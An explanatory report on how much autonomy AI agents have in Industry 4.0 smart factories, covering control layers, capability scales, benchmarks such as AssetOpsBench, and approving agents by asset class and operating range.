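# AI Governance in Industry 4.0: How Smart-Factory Autonomy Differs from Other Deployments

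## What Industry 4.0 is and how much autonomy its factories have

Industry 4.0 is the programme of networking machines, products and software so that a factory can make production decisions locally and automatically. The name originated in Germany in 2011. A smart factory is a plant built or refitted to work this way. Its machines report their own wear, its workpieces carry tags with their processing history, and its software moves jobs elsewhere when a machine breaks down. Since about 2023, researchers and manufacturers have been adding large language models to such plants, along with software that can plan and act over many steps.

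AI governance means deciding what such software may do, who checks it and who answers for the result. Factories had automatic control for decades before they had AI, so governance there has to start by establishing how much the newer systems decide by themselves, and about what.

### Origin and design principles

Industry 4.0 refers to a supposed fourth industrial revolution, based on networked production. In the usual account, water and steam power brought the first, electricity and the assembly line the second, and electronics and computer control the third. The term was introduced publicly in 2011 at the Hannover Messe, the German industrial trade fair. *Topological Data Analysis in Smart Manufacturing* (Uray, Giunti and colleagues, 2023) credits the German government with coining it to promote the shift to networked production. The paper names flexibility as the main motive, meaning that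 machines can adapt to each order, even one for a single piece.

A working group then turned the slogan into a plan. Its final report, *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0*, came out on 8 April 2013 from acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering. That day, the group presented its recommendations to Chancellor Angela Merkel in Hannover. The next day, according to acatech's *Towards the fourth industrial age*, the trade associations BITKOM, VDMA and ZVEI set up a joint body, the Plattform Industrie 4.0, to coordinate the effort.

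Agreement on what the term meant came more slowly. Hermann, Pentek and Otto (2016), in *Design principles for industrie 4.0 scenarios*, observed that companies and universities had made Industry 4.0 a priority without any generally accepted understanding of it. They combined a quantitative text analysis with a literature review and extracted design principles, of which Uray and colleagues list four:

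- interconnection: sensors, machines and people all connect with one another;
- information transparency: information about every component is open within the system, so that operators can make well-informed decisions;
- decentralised decisions: cyber-physical systems (machines with computing and a network link built in) decide on the information they have, and pass a decision upward when something interferes or when aims conflict;
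- technical assistance: the equipment helps people to decide and to solve problems, and takes over hard or unsafe tasks.

The principle of decentralised decisions includes a rule for escalation, which means handing a decision from an agent to a person or to a higher automatic layer. But the principles don't specify how much autonomy a system should have. A conveyor controller that picks a lane for a parcel satisfies them, and so does software that replans a week of production. Critics have dismissed the term Industry 4.0 as marketing, and this vagueness gives them some grounds. (Industry 5.0, a later European label, adds human-centred values to the programme.) Determining how much autonomy a given factory has requires examining its control systems.

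### The control layers of an example plant

Our example is an invented plant that mills gears and shafts for gearboxes from steel blanks and then hardens them in furnaces. Its milling machines come from several makers, and the oldest is about thirty years older than the newest. The newest machines send hundreds of readings a second, while the oldest one's controller reports only whether the machine is running, stopped or faulty. Robots load and unload the machines, and driverless trolleys take the parts to the furnaces. Fans inside each furnace circulate the hot gas so that the load heats evenly, and a weak fan can leave soft spots in the steel.

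Three industrial agents work across this plant. An industrial agent is software that pursues a production goal by reading plant data, choosing actions and either carrying them out or proposing them. One schedules jobs, one handles maintenance and one tries to keep the energy bill down.

Most modern factories share the same layers of control beneath the agents. The trade publication TechTarget stresses that these layers are real automation, but that running them is different from letting an AI agent decide what a production line should do. The reaction times below are order-of-magnitude estimates based on ordinary engineering practice, and individual plants differ.

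| Layer | Work | Typical reaction time | In the example plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, motors, valves | Measure and move | Milliseconds or less | A vibration sensor on a furnace fan |
| Programmable logic controller (PLC) | Reads inputs, runs the control program, sets outputs, starts again | About 1 to 100 milliseconds | Switches the heaters to hold the furnace at its set temperature |
| Supervisory control (SCADA) | Shows operators the process, raises alarms, passes new settings down | Seconds to minutes | An operator sees a fan running hot and slows it |
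| Production software (manufacturing execution system, MES) | Releases jobs, tracks parts and quality | Minutes to a shift | Sends the next batch of shafts to a free mill |
| Business planning (enterprise resource planning, ERP) | Handles orders, stock, purchasing and delivery dates | Days to months | Promises a customer 400 gears by the end of the month |

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs a machine's control program in a fixed, fast cycle. PLCs and other equipment that monitors or drives physical processes are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT. Safety functions, such as stopping a robot when someone enters its area, normally run on a separate, protected system.

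Reaction time largely settles where an AI agent can sit. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, report that their language-model agent typically answered a standard question in under 30 seconds and took up to two minutes over a hard one. In 30 seconds a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle runs its program 3,000 times. An agent of this kind therefore cannot hold a furnace at temperature. It can change a schedule, a temperature setting or a work order, and the faster layers turn the change into heat and motion. (Small specialised models can run far faster, so the point applies to agents that reason in text.)

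In the traditional arrangement, each layer exchanges data mainly with the layers next to it. Industry 4.0 loosens this restriction, so a maintenance agent in the office network can read the vibration of a single fan, and an energy agent can request a new fan speed without going through an operator. Fewer steps then separate a software decision from a moving part, but some remain. *Industrial Agentic AI*, a survey by Ren, Wang and colleagues (October 2026), describes an architecture in which every physical command still passes through the equipment's existing control logic and its interlocks, which block an action under set conditions. For example, an interlock can keep a furnace door from opening while the chamber is hot.

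Many smart factories also keep digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model of one asset (any item of plant that people track and maintain, such as a robot, furnace, pump or controller) or of a whole process, updated with live data. A twin of a furnace might use gas temperatures, fan speed and the weight of the load to estimate the temperature at the core of a gear, where no sensor can go. An engineer or an agent can then try a slower fan on the twin before trying it on the furnace. Some engineers reserve the term for models that also send settings back to the machine, and call a model that only receives data a digital shadow. A twin that sends settings back gives software another way to act on the plant, so someone has to decide what it may send. Errors in sensors and equations affect both kinds of model, so a good result on the twin is evidence but not proof that the change will work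 on the furnace.

### Which decisions, within what limits, with whose approval

Autonomy is the range of decisions a system may make and carry out without a person's approval. To define an agent's autonomy, a plant has to specify which decisions the agent may make, within what limits, and with whose approval.

In the example plant, the energy agent may run the furnace fans at 80 to 100 per cent of rated speed and delay the start of a heating cycle by up to 20 minutes without approval. Beyond those limits, it needs the process engineer's approval. The scheduling agent may choose which mill takes a job, and in what order, for the current shift, but a planner must approve anything that would move a delivery date. The maintenance agent can request an inspection by itself, but only a maintenance planner can take a machine out of service on its advice.

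These answers vary independently, so the word "autonomous" alone does little to describe a factory. A PLC may switch a heater thousands of times a day without approval but be unable to choose the target temperature. An agent may draft a maintenance plan for the entire plant but have no power to carry out any of it. TechTarget's list of questions for buyers comes close to these three (is the agent recommending, routing, monitoring or acting, and what can it do without approval?) and usefully adds one about what happens when the agent has stale or incomplete data. A fan speed of 80 per cent may be harmless while the temperature readings are right but ruin a batch when a sensor has drifted, so a limit chosen for normal conditions can be relied on only while someone, or something, can tell that conditions are normal.

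### Thin and thick autonomy

Two agents with identical permissions can still differ in how they reach a decision. Fixed automation follows an engineer's program, such as one that switches on the heater when the furnace is too cool. Multi-agent systems, which manufacturing researchers have studied for decades, leave more decisions to the agents. In the contract-net protocol, a common design, a scheduler announces a job, each machine's agent replies with a bid (say, the time at which it could finish), and the scheduler awards the job to the best bidder. The machine's agent can choose whether to bid and what to offer, but it can't propose anything else because the designer fixed the message types, the vocabulary and the objective in advance.

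Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, calls this thin autonomy, meaning freedom of choice inside a fixed protocol. Zhang contrasts it with the thick autonomy of agents built on foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. A thick agent can write or change part of the protocol while it runs. It can express a need that its designer never put into the vocabulary, work around a tool that has failed in a new way, or reopen a sub-goal that no longer makes sense. Zhang's example is a near-future plant that makes housings for medical devices. A scheduling agent negotiates with agents for individual presses, finds that the best press is already committed, and resolves the conflict by splitting one job across two machines. A contract-net system could do the same only if somebody had foreseen split jobs and written a message for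 them.

Zhang's strict definition of Agent Manufacturing sets six conditions. The agents must accept goals in open-ended language, make long plans, use machines and software (including tools they did not encounter in training), negotiate with one another, retain memory between episodes, and give people a way to override, escalate and audit. Production software whose chat window maps each request to one of a fixed set of actions fails the first condition and probably the second. The condition on override and audit is odd in a definition that Zhang means to be descriptive, because it excludes factories whose agents nobody could stop.

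In Zhang's account, Industry 4.0 factories have little autonomy, because people decide what to make, how to schedule it and how to respond to a novel disturbance, while AI is a service that human-designed workflows call on. This is consistent with the principle of decentralised decisions if the local decisions are made within those workflows, as when a carrier chooses its route between two fixed stations. On this reading, foundation-model agents go beyond the scope of the 2013 programme, although they run on its networks and sensors.

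Zhang's argument matters most for safety. Engineers can validate fixed automation against standards for deterministic systems, and they can prove a negotiation protocol correct. But Zhang regards verifying thick agents as an open research problem, and holds that the older field's solution of bounding the protocol does not transfer to them.

That argument is convincing about the agent's reasoning but less so about its actions. In the architecture that Ren and colleagues describe, each tool available to the agent has a defined function, a fixed input format and its own access permissions. The energy agent may settle on any fan speed, but an interface built this way will accept only 80 to 100 per cent. Designers can therefore limit what an agent can do, as before, even though they can no longer limit what it can express. However, a series of permitted steps can still have a bad combined result,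 and a fluent but mistaken recommendation can persuade a person to do what the interface would have refused. Zhang mentions hybrid designs in which a language model reasons and a classically certified layer executes, but considers where to draw the boundary between the two an unsolved problem.

### Five levels of capability

Ren and colleagues propose a finer scale for industrial agents, with five levels. Each comes with a statement of what remains for people.

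| Level | What the agent does | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool assistance | Finds documents, summarises production data and runs calculations on explicit instruction | Goals, choice of key steps, final decisions |
| 2. Task execution | Completes a well-defined task in several steps, such as a routine fault diagnosis | Whatever is unexpected or outside the task |
| 3. Scenario expertise | Handles a whole field of work, such as maintenance decisions or scheduling, and adjusts to feedback | Confirmation of safety-critical and other weighty decisions |
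| 4. Cross-process autonomy | Coordinates several processes, machines and information systems | Supervision of major failures, high-risk operations and anything beyond the authorised range |
| 5. Self-evolution | Improves its own knowledge, strategies and skills from long experience | Constraints, validation procedures and governance of the changes |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the biggest for governance. At Level 3, a person confirms important decisions before they take effect, while at Level 4 a person supervises and intervenes in exceptional cases, which requires someone to notice them in time. Level 5, where an agent can revise its own methods, is more a separate dimension than a further step, because an agent confined to one small task could also do this.

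The scale ranks agents by what they can do, not by what a plant allows. A manager might buy an agent capable of Level 4 work and only let it write reports. The example plant's maintenance agent can diagnose faults across many machines, as at Level 3, but the most it is allowed to do is request an inspection. Ren and colleagues provide for such restrictions with a verification module that checks each proposal against physical equations, operating limits and safety requirements. The module holds any action that needs human authorisation until the system has a record of the approval.

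### A maintenance agent at work

Zhou and Patel, two researchers at IBM, built an agent for chillers that illustrates what these systems do from minute to minute. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools water for a building or an industrial process. The researchers used real data from 11 chillers, including 4,392 work orders (records of maintenance jobs), 1,995 alerts and 542 anomalies. Engineers had written the work orders by hand in shop jargon and without consistent labels, so Zhou and Patel first used language models and an ISO standard on reliability data to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, and labelled the records with them.

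A user types a request in plain English, and the agent answers by repeating three steps. In the Thought step, the model writes out what it should do next. In the Action step, it writes Python code, which the system runs. In the Observation step, the system adds the output or error message to the model's input, and the next Thought builds on it.

In one worked example, a user requests all the preventive work orders for one machine in 2017. The agent's first Thought is to fetch every work order for that year and keep only the preventive ones, and the code calls two ready-made functions to do this. The second Thought is to save the result, and the code converts the dates to text and writes a file. The third gives the user the file's location. After a run, a reviewing model reads the whole sequence and grades the task as accomplished, partly accomplished or not accomplished. If the grade is too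 low, the agent can start again with notes on what went wrong.

Harder requests ask the agent for a recommendation. In one, the user reports that a chiller's cooling load has gone above its upper bound and asks for the three most suitable work orders. In another, the agent must check about three weeks of data from the spring of 2020 for early signs of fouling (deposits that hinder heat transfer) and recommend a work order if nobody has opened one. No step in the cycle opens a valve or stops a compressor. The agent is largely free to choose how it analyses the records, but a person decides whether to send a technician to the machine.

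Zhou and Patel tested the agent on 36 tasks. On a single attempt it completed 72 per cent of them with Granite, a small IBM model, and 56 per cent with Mistral Large. Most failures were broken code: syntax errors, undefined variables and endless loops over the format of a file. Both models are old by the standard of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. A separate comparison using Granite will probably stay relevant for longer. Given up to five rounds of review and retry, the agent finished 29 tasks with the written Thought step and 20 without it.

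The forecasts deserve more suspicion than the code. The system predicts a chiller's next work order with a Markov model, which takes the type of the current work order and counts what followed that type over the previous two years. It predicted the next job correctly 65.4 per cent of the time for Chiller 13 and 29.4 per cent of the time for Chiller 9. But 68.3 per cent of Chiller 13's work orders were routine maintenance, and the most common job on Chiller 9 made up 30.4 per cent of that machine's work orders. Unless the test period was unusual, always guessing the most common job would have been right about as often, which a planner can't easily see when the forecast is written in confident prose.

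### What factories use today

Foundation-model agents in industry mostly coordinate and advise, and they seldom control equipment directly. According to TechTarget, agents help determine what needs attention, which technician should go, which part the job requires and when a person should review a recommendation. Vendors are expanding into this work. IFS, which sells software for managing industrial assets and field service, bought the agent company TheLoops in 2025 and markets its agents as digital co-workers, a phrase TechTarget treats as hype. Ren and colleagues are far more enthusiastic about the technology, but they agree that industrial use is at an early stage and often follows predefined workflows, and that existing methods remain limited in process decisions and control.

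Zhang cites a systematic survey by Henkel and colleagues of foundation-model agents in industrial automation. Three quarters of the systems were at technology readiness levels 4 to 6 on a nine-level scale, which range from a laboratory test to a demonstration in a realistic setting. Only 9.1 per cent came with deployment-oriented evidence. Neither figure is a rate of adoption, because the survey covers reported systems rather than the systems factories run. Most of the surveyed systems assist users, monitor equipment or optimise a process.

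Maturity also varies with the kind of work. Zhang ranks interpreting requirements as the most mature use, citing Siemens design copilots at Thyssenkrupp, and open-ended negotiation between departments or suppliers as the least mature. According to Zhang, the models can do parts of diagnosis under laboratory conditions but are nowhere near reliable enough for industrial use.

The most detailed evidence from inside companies comes from interviews with 16 practitioners in 12 companies, reported in *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026). The paper places each company on a scale from 0 to 5 by the most advanced practice it had in production. (The numbers do not correspond to those of Ren and colleagues.) Seven companies were at Level 1, where staff use AI assistants that the company provides. Four were at Level 2, where agents handle bounded tasks such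 as reviewing code or analysing logs. One was at Level 3, where several agents split a larger job under human direction. Nobody reported anything higher. All the Level 2 companies had a person at least verify the output, and one company under safety regulation required two evaluators for code review.

In four of the twelve, experiments had gone further than production use. One safety-regulated company had built a chain of agents that breaks down malfunction scenarios, rates their severity and drafts a table of requirements. Its safety work requires documented limits on a tool's behavior, which the company could not provide for a system whose output varies from run to run. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues trace such gaps to two causes. The agents lack much of the knowledge that their human colleagues have, because it is scattered across documents and departments or is too confidential to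 share with the model. Companies also have no automatic way to check that an output does what someone intended, so a person must review it, and the review backlog grows with the volume of output.

The study covers software engineering in industrial firms and leaves out the plant floor. Its sample is small and its data are self-reported. Recruitment through professional networks also favoured people already interested in AI, which probably makes adoption look higher than it is. The study doesn't measure caution in production, but a difference in testing suggests that plants would be more cautious. Software teams can compile a program and run tests before anything depends on it, which is why most of the uses in the study were close to code. A new hardening schedule for gears can be tested beforehand only with a simulation or a trial batch. TechTarget also describes slow adoption, but it relies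 on a 2026 qualitative study whose findings closely match this one's, so TechTarget's account and this study should count as one piece of evidence.

None of these works counts the agents in working factories. The closest figure is Zhang's report that China's "AI+ Manufacturing" plan targets 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. The lack of a count matters most for claims that agents seldom have direct control, because those claims rest on the judgement of people who follow the field.

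It also applies only to foundation models. For decades, process plants such as refineries have let conventional optimisers adjust temperatures and flows within fixed limits, with no operator approving each change. The example plant's energy agent is an optimiser of this kind, and few engineers would find it unusual that it is free to set fan speeds without approval. The maintenance agent uses a language model and mostly gives advice, much as the chiller agent does. The scheduling agent is unusual because it also runs on a language model but moves jobs between machines, and robots and carriers with them, without prior human approval.

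## Machines that differ in make, age and purpose

Few factories buy all their equipment at once, and the example plant, with its mills of mixed age and make, is typical. An agent that does well on one machine may do badly on the next, so a manager can't test it once and then assume that it works everywhere. The machines differ in four ways:

- physical type: a furnace fails through burnt-out heaters and a mill through worn spindles, so a warning sign on one may have no counterpart on the other;
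- age and maker: two mills that do the same job can have different motors, sensors and controller software;
- data format and meaning: one controller sends vibration readings and another only a fault code, and two makers may use the same label for different quantities;
- operating condition: a furnace fan draws more power in cold gas than in hot gas, because cold gas is denser, although nothing is wrong with the fan.

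### One vibration reading, several verdicts

The same vibration reading can mean different things on different machines. Engineers often judge large rotating machines by ISO 20816-3, an international standard for industrial machinery above 15 kilowatts. The current edition is ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2022), which ISO lists for revision. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Mechanical Vibration* (2024), sorts readings into four zones. New machines normally fall in Zone A. A machine in Zone B can run long term without restriction, and one in Zone C can run only for a limited time, until there is a chance to repair it. Vibration in Zone D is severe enough to damage the machine.

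The zone limits depend on the machine's power and on whether its base is rigid or flexible. A flexible base moves more under the same force, so its limits are higher. The figures below are vibration velocities in millimetres per second, measured on the bearing housing as a root-mean-square value (a kind of average over the vibration cycle).

| Machine | A/B limit | B/C limit | C/D limit | Zone at 5 mm/s |
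|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 300 kW, rigid base | 2.3 | 4.5 | 7.1 | C |
| Above 300 kW, flexible base | 3.5 | 7.1 | 11.0 | B |
| Above 15 and up to 300 kW, rigid base | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 | D |
| Above 15 and up to 300 kW, flexible base | 2.3 | 4.5 | 7.1 | C |

If two 400-kilowatt fans both vibrate at 5 mm/s, the one on a flexible base can keep running, while the one on a rigid base needs a repair date. A 30-kilowatt furnace fan on a rigid base with the same reading is already in the range where damage is likely. The last row of the table generally doesn't apply to a 30-kilowatt fan on a flexible base, because the standard mostly excludes smaller fans on flexible supports. The manufacturer and the customer have to agree on limits for such a fan from experience.

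A machine's vibration limits can depend as much on how it is run as on how it is built. A support counts as rigid if its lowest natural frequency (the rate at which it would vibrate by itself after a knock) is at least 25 per cent above the machine's main driving frequency, which is usually its speed of rotation. Suppose a large fan turns 25 times a second on a support with a natural frequency of 30 hertz. The threshold is 31.25 hertz, so the support is flexible. If an energy agent slows the fan to 20 turns a second, the threshold falls to 25 hertz and the same support counts as rigid. On a literal reading, the B/C limit then drops from 7.1 to 4.5 mm/s. An engineer would probably choose one class for the whole speed range, but somebody has to make that choice before an agent can use the limits.

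All these values are guidelines, and a manufacturer can justify different ones for a particular machine. An agent still needs the facts they depend on, such as the type of base, which even a more capable model can't work out from the number 5 alone.

### Drift

Heterogeneity means differences between machines at one time, while drift is a change in one machine, or in its sensors, over time. For example, a bearing wears, dust builds up on a fan blade, or a temperature probe gradually comes to read three degrees low.

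Mismatch between machines and drift over time both break a model trained elsewhere, because the relation it learned between readings and faults does not hold on the machine it now monitors. A mismatch is present from the first day, so a good acceptance test can catch it, but drift sets in after the test and only repeated checks will find it. Ren and colleagues list drift among the main unsolved problems of industrial agents, which in their view still cannot adapt continually as data and equipment conditions change.

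ISO 20816-3 has a separate criterion for drift, under which a rise or fall of more than 25 per cent of the B/C limit counts as significant even if the machine is still in an acceptable zone. For the two large fans, that is a change of about 1.1 mm/s on the rigid base and 1.8 mm/s on the flexible one. The comparison is valid only if the technician measures at the same point and under about the same operating conditions, because a change of load can otherwise look like wear.

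### Too many combinations to test

A supplier might respond by testing its maintenance agent on every combination of machine and operating conditions, but it would have few labelled faults for each one. Suppose its customers have 12 types of machine, each of which runs in 5 operating modes with 4 versions of controller software, for a total of 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 combinations. A collection of 1,200 labelled faults would be large by industrial standards, but it averages only five per combination. If the supplier trains on four of them and tests on the fifth, each combination gets a single test case. If the machines can also have either rigid or flexible bases, there are 480 combinations, with an average of 2.5 faults each. Real faults also cluster on a few common machines, so many combinations would have none.

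The arithmetic overstates the problem in one respect, because the combinations aren't independent. A worn bearing behaves similarly in many pumps, and a new software version may change only a file's layout. Engineers can therefore pool data across machines if they know which differences are harmless. The remedies below are meant to help identify those differences.

### Common formats and common meanings

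Converting data between machines is an old problem. Raptis, Passarella and Conti (2019), in *Data Management in Industry 4.0*, surveyed work from 2015 to 2018 and already described typical data integration as involving large volumes of data and many format conversions. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, partly blame commercial incentives for the problem, because each vendor of connected devices shipped its own software and interfaces, and customers found it hard to switch.

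Industry 4.0 handles differences between machines mainly through the Asset Administration Shell, a standard that the Plattform Industrie 4.0 developed for describing assets digitally. Each shell identifies its asset and contains submodels that each cover one subject, such as the nameplate, technical data or maintenance history. A property in a submodel can refer to an entry in a shared dictionary, such as the product classification ECLASS, that gives the property's definition and unit. An agent can then look up an unfamiliar fan's rated power in the same place, and under the same definition, as any other fan's.

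The shell is only as useful as the information people put in it. Somebody has to write one by hand for the thirty-year-old mill, and the mill will still lack a vibration sensor. The dictionary reference is also optional, and a correct reference can hide a difference in practice. Two makers might both report "vibration velocity" in millimetres per second, but one gives the root-mean-square value and the other the peak. For a simple back-and-forth motion, the peak is about 1.41 times as high, so a peak of 5 mm/s is a root-mean-square value of about 3.5, which puts the large fan on a rigid base in Zone B. Because the two makers' files would match in every field, the agent would read the 5 as a root-mean-square value, place the fan in Zone C and order a repair it doesn't need. A reading can also mislead the agent if the sensor is on the fan's thin cover, a type of surface ISO advises against,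 instead of its bearing housing.

Morabito and Tatipamula call for semantic interoperability, meaning that systems agree on what data mean as well as on how to exchange them, but warn against fixing standards for AI agents too early. They argue that models and prompts change within days or weeks while machines stay in service for years or decades, so a bad interface could outlast many generations of the software that uses it. They base this argument on the history of the internet rather than a study of factories, but a plant with a thirty-year-old mill clearly has the same mismatch in lifetimes.

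Another remedy is to adapt the model to each machine. An engineer takes a model trained on many fans and adjusts it with data from a particular fan. Normal running data are easy to collect, so the model can learn what is usual for that fan. Faults are much harder to learn because the fan may not have had any. Frequent adaptation can also lead the model to treat damage as normal. Suppose vibration in a large fan on a rigid base starts at 2 mm/s and rises by 0.3 mm/s a month. If the model relearns "normal" every month, the change it measures never comes near the 1.1 mm/s that would count as significant, yet after a year vibration is at 5.6 mm/s, well into Zone C. Adapted models therefore also need fixed limits, which for this class of machine would have triggered an alarm at 4.5 mm/s, in the ninth month.

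### AssetOpsBench

The best-known test of language-model agents on industrial equipment is IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Zhou and Patel also built the chiller agent described earlier. The team spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing 141 maintenance tasks about four chillers and two air handling units in a data centre. The agents can use 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how components fail and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years.

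Four specialised agents handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders, and a coordinating agent directs them. Patel and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating them. In the Agent-As-Tool arrangement, the coordinator calls one specialist, reads the answer and decides what to do next. In Plan-Execute, the coordinator writes the whole plan before carrying it out.

One task is to forecast the energy that Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. Its recorded power input for the days before is exactly zero because the chiller was off. A good agent has to recognise this and decline to forecast, since treating the zeros as ordinary data will produce a neat but worthless prediction.

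The researchers tested seven models: gpt-4.1, two versions of Llama 4, two of Llama 3, Mistral Large and the small Granite 3 8B. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 did best under Agent-As-Tool, completing 65 per cent of tasks, but fell to 38 per cent under Plan-Execute, where no model exceeded 46 per cent. Granite passed 18 of 22 tasks on failure modes and 19 of 23 on forecasting, but only 2 of 36 on work orders.

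About a tenth of the failures the researchers classified came from not asking for clarification. When they let the specialists ask the coordinator questions, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 59 to 66 per cent, overtaking gpt-4.1 by one point. Maverick also graded every answer. Patel and colleagues had chosen it as the judge because it agreed with human experts better than gpt-4.1 did on a sample of 40 tasks, but it was still grading its own work, so the one-point lead is weak evidence that it performed better.

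Agents' scores varied widely on other equipment. They completed only four of 15 tasks (26.7 per cent) about compressors on metro trains, but were nearly perfect on 42 tasks from a production system that assesses asset health from work orders. The difference can't be attributed to asset class alone, because the tasks and data also differed, and the compressor set was small. Still, the result shows that a score on chillers can be a poor predictor of the score on other equipment.

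These tasks also do not involve a real machine. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) points out that many industrial tests consist of exam-like questions, whereas a real machine may change state when somebody intervenes, so an agent that acts on a wrong diagnosis can alter the problem it is trying to solve.

### What a knowledge graph changed

*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) attributes many of agents' failures on AssetOpsBench to data access rather than reasoning. Agents invented equipment identifiers and sensor readings, miscounted events spread over several files, and couldn't trace dependencies between machines.

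The remedy was a knowledge graph, a database that stores things as points and the relations between them as labelled links. A chiller is linked to each of its sensors, and each sensor is linked to the failures it can reveal. A program can follow one type of link to find which sensors detect overheating. With the original files, a language model has to match a list of failures in one format against a list of sensors in another. With the graph, the model translates the user's question into a database query, the database searches and counts, and the model puts the result into words.

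The main comparison used 139 of the scenarios.

| Data and method | Language model | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original files, agent reasons over them | GPT-4 (quoted baseline) | 91 (65%) |
| Graph, model writes queries | GPT-4 | 114 (82%) |
| Graph, model writes queries | GPT-4o | 115 (83%) |
| Graph, model writes queries | gpt-4.1 | 116 (83%) |
| Graph, programmers wrote the answering routines | None | 137 (99%) |

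Three generations of model gave almost the same result, so the gain evidently didn't come from a better model. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru credit the data layer. That is broadly right, but the graph was only one of their changes. With their first set of instructions to the model, the graph system passed 77 scenarios, or 55 per cent, which is worse than the baseline without a graph. The data were already in a usable common format, but the instructions described the database wrongly, so the model queried properties under names that didn't exist. Correcting the description alone raised the pass rate on questions about failure modes from 30 to 93 per cent.

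The size of the gain is also uncertain. The 65 and 83 per cent come from different scoring methods. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru applied IBM's grading scheme, gpt-4.1 scored 71 per cent with the graph and 65 without it, a gain of about 6 points rather than 17. Even those two scores came from different judging models. They ran each test once, on clean data, with their own graph database. They acknowledge that real plants have noisy sensors, scanned manuals and several names for one machine, so that "CH06" and "Chiller-6" may be the same chiller.

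In the study, a system passed all 467 scenarios of an expanded AssetOpsBench, which covers 26 types of equipment. The system used no language model and relied on routines that programmers had written for the known families of question. The result therefore shows that people can build a system to cover the benchmark, but it is not evidence of how an agent would handle an unfamiliar machine.

A smaller experiment comes closer to answering that question. It used the 88 scenarios about ten kinds of equipment that were missing from the original graph, including pumps, turbines and electric motors. A language model added the missing facts to the graph, tagging each one as machine-written, and the system then answered 72 of the 88 correctly, according to a judging model. It got only 5 of 9 right for electric motors and 6 of 10 for reciprocating engines, mostly because the language model had left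 out failures listed in the answer key. The tags let engineers find and check these facts, but nobody had yet checked them against an authority.

### Newer models

The AssetOpsBench scores above belong to models from 2025 or earlier, and no comparable results for the models of late 2026 appear to be public. The nearest substitute is *PLE* (2026), a set of 85 tasks in physical engineering. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 50.6 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 48.3 and Gemini 4 Argon at 43.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from earlier in the year, scored about 14. Claude Opus 5.5 also did part of the judging, so its narrow lead is weak evidence that it is the best of these models. Although *PLE* doesn't test maintenance, the speed of improvement suggests that current models would score well above the older ones on AssetOpsBench.

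In the same results, Gemini 4 Argon's score ranged from 31.1 to 43.2 per cent depending on which agent program ran it. An approval that names only the model would not distinguish between these configurations.

### Approval by asset class and operating range

A plant should therefore approve an agent for a class of assets, a range of operation, and a particular version of its model, software and data description. This is an inference from the engineering, not a legal requirement, but vibration monitoring already works in a similar way. The zone limits in ISO 20816-3 apply to a group of machines on one kind of support, running steadily within a set speed range, and don't apply in the same form while a machine starts up or slows down. Trip limits, beyond which operators must reduce the vibration or stop the machine, are generally the same for machines of similar design. Alarm limits depend on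 each machine's usual vibration level, and engineers must revise them when that level changes, for example after an overhaul.

An approval for the example plant's maintenance agent might let it request inspections by itself for furnace fans of 15 to 300 kilowatts on rigid bases, running steadily at 80 to 100 per cent of rated speed, with root-mean-square velocity measured at the bearing housing. For any other fan, the agent could only pass the readings to a maintenance planner. The approval would lapse if someone moved a sensor, rebuilt a base, updated the controller or replaced the model, and it would resume after a new test. Most retests would follow software changes, because models change much faster than fans.

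Very narrow classes would bring back the 240 combinations with five faults each, while very wide ones would put both large fans under one limit. A workable rule is to group machines if the same reading requires the same action on all of them, then check the grouping by testing the agent on whole machines left out of its training. Testing on spare readings from familiar machines is easier but overstates the agent's performance, since it has already learned how those machines behave.

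Unlike older, specialised models, language models can read a data sheet and find out that a fan has a flexible base, which may eventually justify much wider classes. But this works only if someone has recorded the base correctly and the agent notices that it needs to check. Both conditions can be tested, and the tests have to cover the equipment in question. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) goes some way towards this by extending AssetOpsBench to electrical transformers, with new scenarios drawn from the diagnostic standards for that equipment.

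## Agents that act on the same production process

Approval by asset class covers one agent at a time, but the three agents in the example plant work on the same furnaces, mills and trolleys. Two agents interact when one's action changes what the other observes or may do, even if they exchange no messages.

### Messages, shared resources and the process itself

Agents interact most visibly through messages. The scheduling agent requests a furnace slot, the energy agent replies with a start time, and anyone can reconstruct the exchange from the log.

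Agents also affect each other through shared resources. A trolley carrying shafts to the furnace can't fetch blanks for a mill. The site's electricity connection has a maximum load, so starting a mill may leave too little power for a furnace.

Agents can affect one another through the physical process, and this is the channel people most easily overlook. Suppose the maintenance agent is about to request an inspection because a worn bearing has increased a furnace fan's vibration. The energy agent then slows the fan from 100 to 80 per cent of rated speed. Vibration usually falls with speed, so the maintenance agent gets a lower reading and may drop the request. The load also heats more slowly, so the batch comes out later than the scheduling agent forecast. None of this would appear in the message log. To find the cause, an engineer would have to compare fan speeds, vibration readings and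 furnace times recorded against the same clock.

### Contract nets and holons

The bidding system described earlier comes from *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). Smith designed it for networks of computers that had to share work, and demonstrated it on a simulated network of sensor stations that mapped vehicle traffic. Each announcement has four main slots: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. In the example plant, an announcement might offer 40 shafts to any mill with a suitable chuck, ask for each mill's finishing time, and close at 10:15. The winner can split the job and announce part of it to others, becoming the manager of those smaller contracts.

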